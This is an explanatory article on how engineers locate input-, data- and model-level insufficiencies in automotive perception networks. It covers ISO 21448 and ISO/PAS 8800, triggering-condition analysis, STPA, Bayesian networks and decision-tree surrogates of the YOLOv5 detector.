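# Locating insufficiencies in inputs, data and models for automotive perception safety

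## What an insufficiency is and where it can lie

Driver-assistance and automated-driving systems rely on neural networks to find pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs in camera images. Such a network can miss a stop sign even when all the hardware and code work as intended. Safety engineers call the shortcoming behind such a failure a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even though no part is broken. To fix an insufficiency, engineers have to locate it, which is usually harder than noticing the failure.

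At night, a car's perception network might miss an unobstructed stop sign forty metres ahead because the car's own headlights reflect off the sign's coating and wash out the red octagon in the image. This failure could have several underlying causes. Perhaps nobody on the project had considered that headlight reflection affects detection, so nobody included it in the specification or tested for it. Perhaps the team knew about it but collected too few examples, such as a dozen images among tens of thousands. Or perhaps the team had plenty of images but the network was unsuitable, for example because it shrinks each image before processing it and loses the sign's faint outline.

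Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiss (2023), in *AI for Safety*, sort the causes of insufficiencies into three levels. At the input level, the network bases its decisions on the wrong factors from the environment. At the data level, the training or test sets have too few suitable samples or an unsuitable distribution. At the model level, the chosen machine learning method does not fit the task. The remedies have little in common, so a team that picks the wrong level can spend months collecting images that its network cannot use.

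The input level is described in terms of factors such as distance, rain and how much of an object is hidden, although an image network takes in only pixels. Engineers use these factors to describe the world and to decide where to film, what to test and how to break down the results. A factor that affects performance but that the analysts have not thought to consider is an unknown unknown. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, define this first level slightly more broadly, as "input space and task", so that it also covers the difficulty of the task itself.

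### What a detector takes in and puts out

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report from the British standards body BSI, gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for an automated vehicle. A video camera supplies frames, each a grid of numbers. A first stage evens out the light, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame, and may reject frames that are too dark or noisy. The detector then draws a bounding box, a rectangle defined by its corner coordinates, around each object it finds and labels the object, for example as "stop sign". Further software merges the results from many frames and from other sensors into a running list of nearby objects, which the vehicle acts on.

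Before training, people have to mark the correct boxes and labels on thousands of images. These annotations are the ground truth. During training, a program repeatedly runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the ground truth, and adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to shrink the difference. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard measures of that difference count every sample equally. Safety engineers consider some errors worse than others, so they have to weight dangerous cases more heavily or include more of them in the training data.

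Networks are tested on images that were not used to train them. In Hawkins's example, the developers train candidate networks on one set of images, use a second set to choose among them, and hand over the chosen network for a final check on a third set, which people outside the development team assemble.

A tester then compares boxes. A real object without a matching box is a false negative, and a box without a real object is a false positive. Boxes rarely line up exactly, so the tester needs a rule for what counts as a match, and the usual one is intersection over union (IoU):

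IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover together

Suppose the true box is 40 pixels square and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far right. The overlap is 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels, the combined area is 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000 pixels, and the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a detection with a cut-off of 0.5, but as both a false negative and a false positive with a cut-off of 0.7.

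The detector also attaches a score between 0 and 1 to its answer. In many networks the score comes from the softmax function, which turns raw class scores z into positive numbers that add up to one:

softmax confidence for class i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "stop sign", "speed limit" and "no sign" give confidences of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Engineers set a threshold and discard predictions that fall below it, so a lower threshold means fewer false negatives and more false positives. Burton and Herd caution against reading 0.84 as an 84% chance of being right, because learning theory would support that reading only under conditions that often fail in practice (independent samples, the same distribution in training and use, and enough data).

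### From safety concern to hazard

Abrecht and colleagues at the supplier Bosch describe the causal chain behind an error such as a missed sign, using terms that follow the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. The chain starts with a safety concern, which is the source of a functional insufficiency in the network. The insufficiency stays latent until a triggering condition, some circumstance in the scene or the sensor input, brings it out. The result is an output insufficiency, meaning a wrong or missing output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle.

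They give two examples, both involving stop signs. In the first, a car meets a type of stop sign that was not in the training images. The safety concern is the lack of training on similar signs, the triggering condition is the new sign, the output insufficiency is the failure to recognise it, and the hazard is that the car drives on. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different one that also orders a stop, the output is still wrong, but the car stops, so there is no hazard. In the second example, someone has placed an adversarial patch in the scene, a pattern that makes the network miss the sign. The safety concern here is brittleness, which means that a small change in the input disrupts the output.

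A log of outputs could look the same in both cases, with a stop sign on the road missing from the list, but photographs of more sign types would not help against the patch. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot work on output insufficiencies directly and have to address the concern behind each one. They group these concerns under four headings: the open world, the data, the characteristics of the network, and analysis and evaluation. The first three correspond roughly to the input, data and model levels. The fourth is a useful addition because a badly chosen metric can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

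Two further distinctions apply at all three levels. One is between insufficiencies of specification and insufficiencies of performance. The 2021 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* defines an insufficiency of specification as a specification, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour in combination with a triggering condition. Its example is a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. A performance insufficiency is a shortfall in what the technical components can do. For learned components, Burton and Herd mention poor generalisation to unseen events and different behaviour under similar inputs.

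Machine learning blurs the border between the two. Training images take the place of a written rule for recognising a stop sign. Burton and Herd therefore treat the selected datasets as an implicit specification, and a gap in the data as a form of specification insufficiency. "Specification" then covers the input level and much of the data level, so an engineer who has traced a failure to the specification still has to find out which level it lies in.

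The second distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness inherent in the situation, such as sensor noise that varies from frame to frame or a lorry that may hide the sign completely. With more samples of the same kind, engineers can measure this randomness better but not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and better data, a better model or a better description of the world can reduce it. The two can be hard to tell apart in a table of test results. If the engineers record distance and rain but not headlight reflection, they will find pairs of tests with identical entries and opposite outcomes, and the difference will look random until someone adds reflection to the table. Burton and Herd place unknown unknowns at the far end of the scale of uncertainty, where no meaningful probability is available, and argue that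 only someone with knowledge from outside the system's perspective can resolve them.

### What the standards require

The older standard series for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software bug, on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, drops that assumption. It is meant to ensure the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, and it covers emergency intervention systems and driving automation from level 1 (assistance with steering or speed) to level 5 (no human driver needed anywhere).

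Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer specifies the function, identifies the hazards and sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as a maximum accident rate derived from traffic statistics. Its engineers then look for potential functional insufficiencies and the conditions that would trigger them. Where the risk is too high, they improve the system, restrict its use or arrange for the driver to take over. The manufacturer then tests the system, decides whether to release it and, after release, monitors it on the road.

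The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A clean stop sign at noon that the detector reads correctly is known and safe. The same sign in thick fog is known and hazardous once tests have shown that the detector misses it, and engineers can then do something about it. A scenario nobody has considered is unknown and may be safe or hazardous. The washed-out sign at the night-time junction was unknown and hazardous until someone looked at the frames. Burton and Herd describe the work as moving as many triggering conditions as possible from unknown to known, so that engineers can make them safe, while keeping the number of unknown hazardous scenarios small. Because those remaining scenarios cannot be listed, manufacturers have to validate that the residual risk is acceptable (clause 11) and keep monitoring vehicles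 in the field for signs that the estimate was wrong (clause 13).

ISO wrote SOTIF for sensing and decision functions in general. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends SOTIF and ISO 26262 to components that use AI. Its additions include a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a life cycle for developing these systems, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on datasets, testing, safety analysis and operation. ISO considered the field too broad and fast-moving to set detailed requirements, so the document gives principles for an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that each project has to build for its own system.

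Hawkins's stop-sign detector shows what this involves. An analysis at vehicle level first settles how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable. From that, from the frame rate and from the distance the car needs to brake comfortably, three requirements on the detector follow:

- It must correctly detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames where a sign exists within 80 metres.
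- Where there is no sign, it must not report one. The wording (no detection "with a probability > 99% per frame") is awkward, and presumably means that at least 99% of such frames should be free of false stop signs.
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The first figure, 95%, is adequate if the misses are scattered. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, and a camera at an assumed ten frames a second takes about 58 pictures in that time. Missing three scattered pictures does no harm. But triggering conditions such as fog persist from one frame to the next, so misses can cluster. A detector that detects nineteen signs in every frame but misses a twentieth entirely also reaches 95%, if each sign appears in the same number of frames. The requirement therefore protects drivers only if engineers also check how the misses cluster.

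Developers cannot train or select a network on metres and miles, so Hawkins translates the three requirements into a single one: a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision summarises the trade-off between them as the confidence threshold moves, with an IoU cut-off deciding what counts as a match, and the mean is taken over classes. The developers still owe a justification that 0.90 really satisfies all three requirements. The detector must also hold that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. (The requirements on the dataset that follow from this belong with the direct inspection of datasets.)

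Most important here, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report to the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI system falls short of its safety requirements or meets them only in part of the input space. The report must list each known insufficiency with the region of the input space it affects. In the example, the selected network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale that stands in for fog. Beyond that level, the vehicle team has to act, perhaps by allowing the system to operate only up to a certain fog density.

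The duty is limited, though, because developers can describe the region only in terms of factors on their list. If fog had not been one of the six, they could have reported only that the detector occasionally fails for no visible reason.

The third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), numbered ISO/TR 4804, covers vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions (levels 3 and 4). It discusses equivalence classes, alongside scenario-based tests, when it deals with the quantity and quality of testing. An equivalence class is a set of inputs that engineers assume to produce the same behaviour, so that one test can stand for all of them. If a system behaves the same way for every stop sign between 20 and 30 metres away in dry daylight, one test replaces thousands. An engineer can often justify such a class for a conventional program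 by reading the code. A neural network has no readable branch for "from 20 to 30 metres", so the engineer needs other evidence that all inputs in the class produce the same behaviour.

All three documents are in flux:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | In force, due for revision | Second edition, at working-draft stage since July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | In force, due for revision | ISO 8800 series, first two parts registered in October 2026 |
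| ISO/TR 4804:2020 | Withdrawn in April 2025 | ISO/TS 5083:2025, itself due for revision |

ISO has so far kept the scope of ISO 21448 unchanged in the new draft. For AI, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will fix the definitions, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set the general requirements, and later parts will refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. A companion report with worked automotive cases, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been in preparation since June 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) replaced ISO/TR 4804. Its main clause headings do not mention equivalence classes, but Hawkins lists equivalence class analysis among the methods for deriving test cases under ISO/PAS 8800.

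### Why a low score does not name the level

If the stop-sign detector scores 0.82 instead of 0.90, the developers know that something is wrong but very little about what. Kurzidem and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the causes, which depend on one another and occur together, so a measured shortfall cannot be straightforwardly mapped to a specific insufficiency.

The levels are easy to confuse because a fault at one tends to produce a fault at the next. A team that has not considered headlight reflection will not film it, so an overlooked factor usually comes with a gap in the data. A thin dataset can make a capable network look inadequate, and a network that is too simple for its task will ignore patterns that the data do contain. In each case the tester sees a run of false negatives at night.

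The score also depends on the mix of test images. For example, a hypothetical detector that misses 2% of signs in clear weather and 40% in dense fog would miss 5.8% overall on a test set with 10% fog, but about 2.4% on roads where fog makes up 1% of encounters. Burton and Herd point out more generally that a failure rate from samples only approximates the rate in operation, because nobody knows the true distribution of triggering conditions on the road. A test set can also omit the same conditions that the training set omits, and then the score is high and the insufficiency stays hidden.

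Breaking the score down by weather or distance shows the developers where the detector fails, but not why. Hawkins's example arrives at the haze limit this way. Hawkins lists refined requirements, design measures, data measures and a renegotiation of what the system has to do as possible responses, but a score that falls as haze thickens gives no basis for choosing among them. The developers could add foggy images and retrain. If the score recovers, the data were probably at fault. If it does not, the network may be too weak, or the new images may differ from the old failures in some respect that nobody recorded.

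To locate an insufficiency, engineers need evidence beyond the test score. They can get some of it before the first test from people who know how cameras and networks tend to fail. Other evidence comes from studying the results more closely, for instance with surrogate models, which are simple, readable models that predict where the detector will go wrong.

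## Expert analysis before testing

Before training a detector, developers already know a good deal about how it may fail. A camera needs contrast, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) needs some of its light to come back, and a network that has mostly seen upright pedestrians may miss one who is squatting. Analysts can use this knowledge to list candidate triggering conditions, then use the list to decide what to film and test. ISO 21448 leaves the method largely open, so analysts can work forwards from something on the road to its effect on the sensor, or backwards from an accident to its possible causes.

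### From the road to the sensor

In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) at Tongji University in Shanghai describe each triggering condition from cause to effect, as a triggering source in the environment, the perception stage it disturbs, and the triggering effect. They apply the scheme to a 2016 Tesla crash in which the camera system did not recognise a tractor-trailer. The source was a white trailer against a bright sky, the stage was feature extraction, and the effect was a false negative.

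The group built two ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of concepts, their properties and the relations between them, to find conditions that have not yet caused a crash. The ontology of sources has three branches. Interactive entities are things the vehicle must perceive and respond to, such as pedestrians and other vehicles. Disturbing entities, such as leaves and litter, are things it should ignore. Environmental modifications, such as rain and light, change the whole scene. A vehicle's properties include its surface material, colour, speed and accessories, and rain has a density and a drop size. The relations describe combinations in which one object hides another, water or light covers a surface, an object carries a lamp, or two objects look alike.

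The other ontology divides perception into stages. A camera receives light, while a lidar sends out a signal that travels, reflects and returns. In both cases, software then extracts features and classifies and tracks the target. Problems at the sensing stage affect the later stages. Fog, for example, degrades the signal and therefore the image, so the network no longer finds the features it needs. Even in a good image, the target itself can be hard to recognise, such as a pedestrian standing behind traffic barrels in clothes of the same colour.

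Analysts generate conditions using a matrix that pairs source properties from one ontology with stage properties from the other. For each pair, they assume the worst plausible case and mark how strongly it helps or harms perception. For example, an obstacle with an extremely unreflective surface gets three minus signs for the strength of the returning laser signal and one for its amount. The analysts then write the harmful pairs as conditions, often specifying that the target is far away because distance makes most of them worse. Finally, they grade each condition from 1 to 4 for probability and criticality, which gives a rough order for testing.

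Xing and colleagues tried this on a self-driving road sweeper of their own, with one camera for pedestrians and cyclists and two lidars for kerbs and obstacles. Seven sources yielded 87 triggering conditions. The team picked 20 typical ones and staged them with real objects on a campus road:

| What the sweeper did | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly hit the target; safety driver intervened | 2 | Water droplets on the lidar |
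| Made a risky manoeuvre after a wrong classification | 6 | Pedestrian squatting at the roadside |
| Hesitated to brake for a pedestrian | 5 | Umbrella hiding the pedestrian's head |
| Behaved in an unintended but harmless way | 2 | Billboard with a picture of a person |
| Showed no unintended behaviour | 5 | Carton made of unreflective material |

Fifteen out of 20 is a good yield, but it cannot be extrapolated to the other 67 conditions because the team did not choose its 20 at random. The worst mark in the matrix also does not guarantee a failure, since an unreflective surface received that mark and the sweeper still handled the carton.

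The tests, like a low score, give little indication of the level at which an insufficiency lies. The sweeper's trouble with the squatting pedestrian could come from the data or from the network. Xing and colleagues consider a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical, and instead reason about which features of a target are visible. Their method is therefore much stronger on optics than on neural networks, and it supplies factors only for the input level.

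### Low sun on a wet road

Sunlight on a wet road is the group's own example of several relations acting together. With a pedestrian added, the chain might run like this:

1. The sun stands low behind the pedestrian, and a film of rainwater has turned the road into a mirror (two sources acting on one surface).
2. The camera receives glare from the sky and again from the road. Parts of its sensor reach their maximum value.
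3. In the image, the pedestrian's upper body is a dark shape with little texture, and the legs dissolve into the glare.
4. The network finds few of the edges and colour patterns that it associates with people.
5. It returns a box with a confidence of, say, 0.35. The threshold is 0.5, so the software discards the box and the pedestrian is missing from the output.

The remedy depends on where the failure occurs. If a backlit pedestrian's legs are faint but present in the pixels, adding more backlit pedestrians to the training set may help. If the sensor has saturated, the information is lost and retraining cannot restore it. A second type of sensor is the obvious answer, but it needs its own analysis. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel (2023) used HAZOP, an established risk analysis method, to look for conditions that degrade camera and lidar at the same time.

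Function decomposition means splitting a driving function into its parts and examining how a condition affects each one. It can show, for example, that a wet road also affects braking. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) split the emergency braking of a robot vehicle into sensing, perception algorithms, decision and actuation. They took candidate conditions from a database based largely on a list in ISO 21448, and propose that developers and domain experts discuss each one. Snow affects sensing because it can produce ghost points that trigger unnecessary braking, while heavy rain affects actuation because the tyres lose grip.

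Their formula for the minimum safe distance to a stationary object is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b

where v is the speed, ρ the response time, a the greatest acceleration during that time and b the braking deceleration. With their values (50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s²), d is about 40 metres. Suppose the wet surface cuts the deceleration to 3 m/s². Then d is about 57 metres, and the network has to find the pedestrian 17 metres earlier, in just the light that makes pedestrians hard to find.

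An analyst could easily miss the combination of low sun and a wet road. For simplicity, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues add only one triggering condition at a time in their first round, so the analyst would list low sun under sensing and the wet road under actuation without considering them together.

### From the accident back to the road

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, works backward from losses to their causes. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, and draw the system as a set of controllers, actuators and sensors. For each command in the drawing, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early or late, or too long or short. They then look for reasons the controller might issue an unsafe command.

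Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied system-theoretic process analysis at TU Braunschweig to a level 4 vehicle and a single hazard, driving too close to a pedestrian. They considered two cases, one where the car fails to stop for someone in its lane and one where it leaves the lane towards someone nearby. From these they derived 14 unsafe commands. They set aside two that involved remote human operators, and the other twelve led to 103 loss scenarios. Of these, 48 had causes such as a broken control unit, which ISO 26262 covers. For the remaining 55, the team described 18 triggering conditions in the car's surroundings.

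Low sun is one of the conditions the team identified by working backward from a scenario in which the car reacts too late to a person. The car reacts late because perception supplied wrong information, which happened because the sun dazzled a sensor that was not robust enough. Some conditions bear on more than 40 scenarios, so one fix may remove many scenarios. But a scenario may remain after many fixes, because some have up to 14 possible conditions.

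Standard STPA can stop at "perception supplied wrong information", but an engineer still has to find out whether the inputs, data or model are at fault. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends the causal analysis to how a driving network is developed, and lists poor data quality, faulty annotation and unsuitable network architecture among the causes of perception errors. These give the engineer hypotheses to check at the data and model levels.

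*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) addresses components that analysts never examine. Its example, from Qualcomm, is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception component that recognises a motorway can be rated QM (quality management), meaning that ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible. But on a similar road beside the motorway, the component may wrongly place the car on the motorway, and the system may offer hands-off driving. If the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit something. The team assessed this scenario for functional insufficiencies and found a potentially severe and not easily controllable hazard that the QM rating had hidden.

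Abbaspour and colleagues recommend STPA among other methods, but they build a cause tree, which branches backwards from a collision. One branch leads to a latent learning problem, but the tree does not show at which level that problem lies. They derive testable requirements from their analyses, such as a takeover request within 100 milliseconds when confidence that the car is in its operational design domain falls below 0.80. They present these as a proof of concept.

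### Language models as analysts

Much of this work is filling in tables, and researchers have begun to give it to language models. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a model wrote 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes, and annotators familiar with STPA judged 49 of them correct and useful. The brake system came from the STPA handbook and the prompts included handbook examples, which makes the result less impressive. The evaluation also covered only the scenarios the model proposed, so it doesn't show whether the model missed important ones.

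*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is more directly relevant to that gap. Models from five vendors performed STPA on hardware systems, and their thoroughness differed by a factor of more than three. When a model separately analysed the tool itself, all 156 unsafe commands had a linked hazard and a derived safety constraint. The software creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error, then one constraint for every slot, so these links are complete even if the drawing of the system leaves something out.

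Simulation provides a check that does not depend on the model's own records. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), one language model proposes scenarios, a second criticises them, and the revised scenarios run in a simulator. Depending on the scores, the first model varies a promising scenario or tries something new. Clustering the results then helps identify triggering conditions. Hodge and colleagues report that the framework, running on a laptop, found more edge cases and hazards than baseline techniques. However, its scenarios consist of obstacles, waypoints and goals for a navigation system. Finding a condition such as low sun on a wet road this way would require a simulator that renders the glare faithfully.

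### How complete the lists are

Xing and colleagues say that their ontologies allow analysts to generate triggering conditions "comprehensively and systematically". The method does seem systematic, because analysts have to consider pairings they would otherwise skip, and the completed matrix is a record that others can check. The claim that it is comprehensive is harder to accept, because a matrix can only combine the concepts in its rows and columns.

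Such an ontology can miss the case where a car's own headlights wash out a stop sign. Signs, reflective surfaces and artificial light are all ordinary entries in it, but Xing and colleagues define triggering sources as elements of the environment, which excludes the car under analysis. An analyst who thinks of the headlights can easily add them, but otherwise the matrix will look complete without them. STPA has the same weakness. Graubohm and colleagues warn that if analysts forget one form of hazardous behaviour, they will also miss every command and scenario that would have followed from it.

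A longer list of conditions is not necessarily more informative, because it may only divide the same conditions more finely. Graubohm and colleagues use a single entry for rainfall, while the Tongji ontology distinguishes drizzle, moderate rain, rain with wind and sleet. Combining conditions increases the number even faster. The sweeper's 87 conditions form 3,741 pairs, and the team had time for only 20 tests.

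It is hard to say how much lists vary between human experts, because neither group reports having a second team repeat its analysis. The threefold spread among language models suggests that the method alone does not determine the result. Graubohm and colleagues reject the related criticism that STPA is haphazard brainstorming, arguing that analysts search for causes of specific hazards and so rely less on individual experience. They concede that how to verify that an analysis is thorough remains an open question. Wan (2025) still saw no mature method for systematically identifying triggering conditions in a TU Munich thesis from November 2025, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*.

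Defenders of expert analysis can reply that the first list need not be complete, because engineers revise it as tests bring new cases, as they do with equivalence classes. Zhu, Philipp and Howar (2025), in *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles*, build their testing strategy around such an iterative process. This is a good reply if the experts can tell from the results where to look.

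### Revising the list with recorded data

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, have a procedure for this. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow a direct influence. Every node has a table of probabilities that depend only on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, and the tables multiply to give the probability of a whole situation:

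Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ Pr(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

Experts drew the arrows in the diagram, where weather affects road condition and illumination, and these affect reflection. Reflection, occlusion and truncation (an object cut off at the edge of view) affect whether the detector misses an object. The numbers in the tables came from counting cases in the data. For example, if the detector missed 10 of 1,000 fully visible cars under otherwise equal conditions, the entry is 0.01.

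The recordings came from four lidars on the roof of a car, driven mostly on European motorways, and the detector was a neural network. Adee and colleagues learned the tables from 80% of the data and looked for surprises in the rest. For each object they calculated a p-value, the share of training cases with an outcome at least as improbable. They flagged a scene if more than 5% of its objects were surprising at the 5% level. On average they flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for two experts to look at.

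For missed objects, the experts found no new explanation in 29 flagged scenes and at least one candidate in 33. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up most often, 20 times each. Other candidates included vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving), driving context (motorway or city), construction, and cars loaded on a trailer. The experts also cited labelling errors eight times, which are faults in the ground-truth data rather than road conditions.

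To check a candidate, the team added it to the network, relearned the tables and counted the flagged scenes again. Only three candidates went through this step:

- Traffic density cut the number of flagged scenes by about 25% for missed objects and 50% for occlusion. The experts accepted it as a new triggering condition for misses.
- Vehicle activity raised the number by 29%, and they rejected it.
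- Driving context lowered it by 4%, which they called inconclusive, since the data held 199,645 points from motorways and 863 from cities. (Elsewhere the paper puts the whole dataset at about twenty thousand instances, and it does not explain the difference.)

So the procedure found a condition missing from the experts' diagram. The idea may not have been new, though, because the paper's introduction already mentions traffic density as a possible influence on lidar, citing the team's earlier work. A drop in flagged scenes also shows only that the network fits better. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third, missing variable might explain the apparent effect of traffic density, and that the network may remain incomplete after many rounds.

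The defenders' reply therefore holds for conditions that occur in the recordings, surprise the network and can be recognised by an expert in a scene. Even then, testing the idea requires labelled data, and the team had no labels for cars on trailers. If a condition never occurs in the recordings, there is no scene to flag, and engineers can at best estimate statistically how much remains unseen. In a later doctoral thesis, Adee concludes that engineers can never rule out complete ignorance of some conditions for vehicles in an open environment.

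## Surrogate models that predict a detector's errors

Adee and colleagues relied on experts to draw the links between conditions. With a surrogate model, a learning algorithm does more of this. Engineers supply a table of test results, and the algorithm finds which properties of a scene are associated with objects that the detector missed or located poorly.

### Building the table and the model

In the general scheme that *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes, engineers train a surrogate, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, to approximate a more complex "teacher". Often both models take the same inputs. That would be pointless for an image network, since a tree that splits on the brightness of individual pixels is no easier to read than the network. Engineers who study detectors therefore give the surrogate a description of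 the scene instead of the image:

1. They collect scenes with known properties, either from a simulator or from annotated recordings.
2. They run the trained detector on the images without changing its weights, and record what it outputs for each object.
3. They build a table with one row per object (or per image). A row might read "stop sign, 40 metres, not hidden, no rain, confidence 0.12". The pixels are no longer needed.
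4. They train a readable model on most of the rows to predict the last entry from the others, and test it on the remaining rows.
5. They read the model to see which properties lead to which output.

The last entry can be either the detector's raw output, such as its confidence, or a judgment of whether that output was correct. The judgment requires ground truth, but it relates more directly to safety because a detector can be confident and wrong.

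The test in step 4 measures the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how closely it agrees with the detector. A surrogate can have perfect fidelity even when the detector itself performs very badly.

### Predicting YOLOv5 from four properties

In *Safety Assessment*, Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues (2022) built surrogates for YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, using scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. A simulator suits this work because it stores the exact position and size of every object.

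Their surrogates had four inputs: the object's distance in metres, its area in square metres, the percentage of it that was hidden, and "noise variance", a single figure covering all environmental disturbances, including rain, fog and random pixel noise. In a 2023 follow-up, Kurzidem and colleagues explain that an input has to be relevant to safety, which they take to mean that it typically causes accidents among human drivers. A different sensor must also be able to measure it, independently of the detector's output.

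The second principle makes sense if the surrogate is to run in the car, where it could use a distance measured by lidar to estimate how much to trust the camera. The first is more doubtful, because networks can fail for reasons that would not affect a human driver, such as an adversarial patch, and a list based on human accidents will tend to leave those out.

The team trained a separate random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, for each of three targets:

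- the softmax confidence
- the shift of the box centre from its true position
- the difference between the size of the predicted box and the true size

A missed object has no box and therefore no shift, so only the confidence forest can represent a complete miss.

The confidence forest was reliable only within certain constraints, and the two box forests only for small shifts. This is a serious limitation because large shifts are the ones that could put a pedestrian in the wrong lane. In the follow-up, the confidence forest had a mean absolute error of 0.08 and a mean squared error of 0.0225. Its root mean squared error was therefore 0.15, almost twice the mean absolute error, which indicates that many predictions were close and a minority were far off. The forest did best where YOLOv5's confidence was very high or very low. Between those extremes, an error of 0.15 can easily move an object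 across a detection threshold of 0.5. Kurzidem and colleagues concluded that the forests were not reliable enough for unrestricted use in safety assessment, and turned to studying the trees themselves.

### How a tree chooses its splits

A decision tree sorts samples through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the object more than 28 metres away?" Each question splits a group of samples (a node) in two. The final groups are called leaves. The tree's prediction for a new object is the mean value of the training samples in the leaf that object reaches.

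The training algorithm looks for the question that makes the two new groups as uniform as possible. It measures the lack of uniformity, or impurity, by the mean squared error of the node's prediction:

f(n) = (1 ÷ Sₙ) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here Sₙ is the number of samples in node n, yᵢ is the confidence that the detector gave to sample i, and ȳ is the mean confidence in the node. The mean is the single prediction with the smallest squared error, so the impurity is simply the variance. A split s produces a left group with S_L samples and a right group with S_R, and its value is the decrease in impurity:

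Δ(s, n) = f(n) − (S_L ÷ Sₙ) f(n_L) − (S_R ÷ Sₙ) f(n_R)

In an example with eight objects, the four near ones have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and the four far ones have 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The overall mean is 0.5. Four confidences are 0.4 away from it and four are 0.3 away, so the variance is (4 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.09) ÷ 8 = 0.125. Splitting the objects into near and far gives group means of 0.85 and 0.15. Every confidence is then 0.05 from its group's mean, so each group has a variance of 0.0025. The split reduces the variance by 0.125 − 0.0025 = 0.1225, or 98%.

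There is a shorter way to get the same number. The variance of a node equals the average variance within its two groups plus the variance between their means. The formula for Δ subtracts the first part, so only the second remains:

Δ = p(1 − p)(ȳ_L − ȳ_R)²

where p is the share of samples that go left. For the eight objects this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.1225. A split is therefore worth most when it separates two large groups with very different means. If the algorithm moved the boundary so that one near object with a confidence of 0.8 landed among the far ones, the decrease would be only about 0.081. The algorithm makes this comparison for each possible boundary on each input it considers, keeps the best, and repeats the process in both new groups.

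A single tree depends heavily on which samples are in the training set. A random forest reduces this dependence by training many trees on different random selections of the data and averaging their predictions, which usually improves accuracy but makes the model harder to read. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a 2020 proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest can be converted into one tree with identical predictions, so the loss of readability is avoidable in principle. However, that tree may still be large, and it would match the forest exactly but not the detector. Kurzidem and colleagues instead read the individual trees, which turned out to be very similar to one another.

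### When the tree stops splitting

Without a limit, the algorithm would keep splitting until nearly every leaf held a single sample. Such a tree would fit its training data perfectly but be of little use on other data. To prevent this, the YOLOv5 study splits a node only if it has more than 10 samples and the split lowers the impurity by at least 0.001. For a node that divides into equal halves, the impurity threshold requires the two mean confidences to differ by at least 0.063, so the algorithm would not separate objects with a confidence of 0.91 from those with 0.92.

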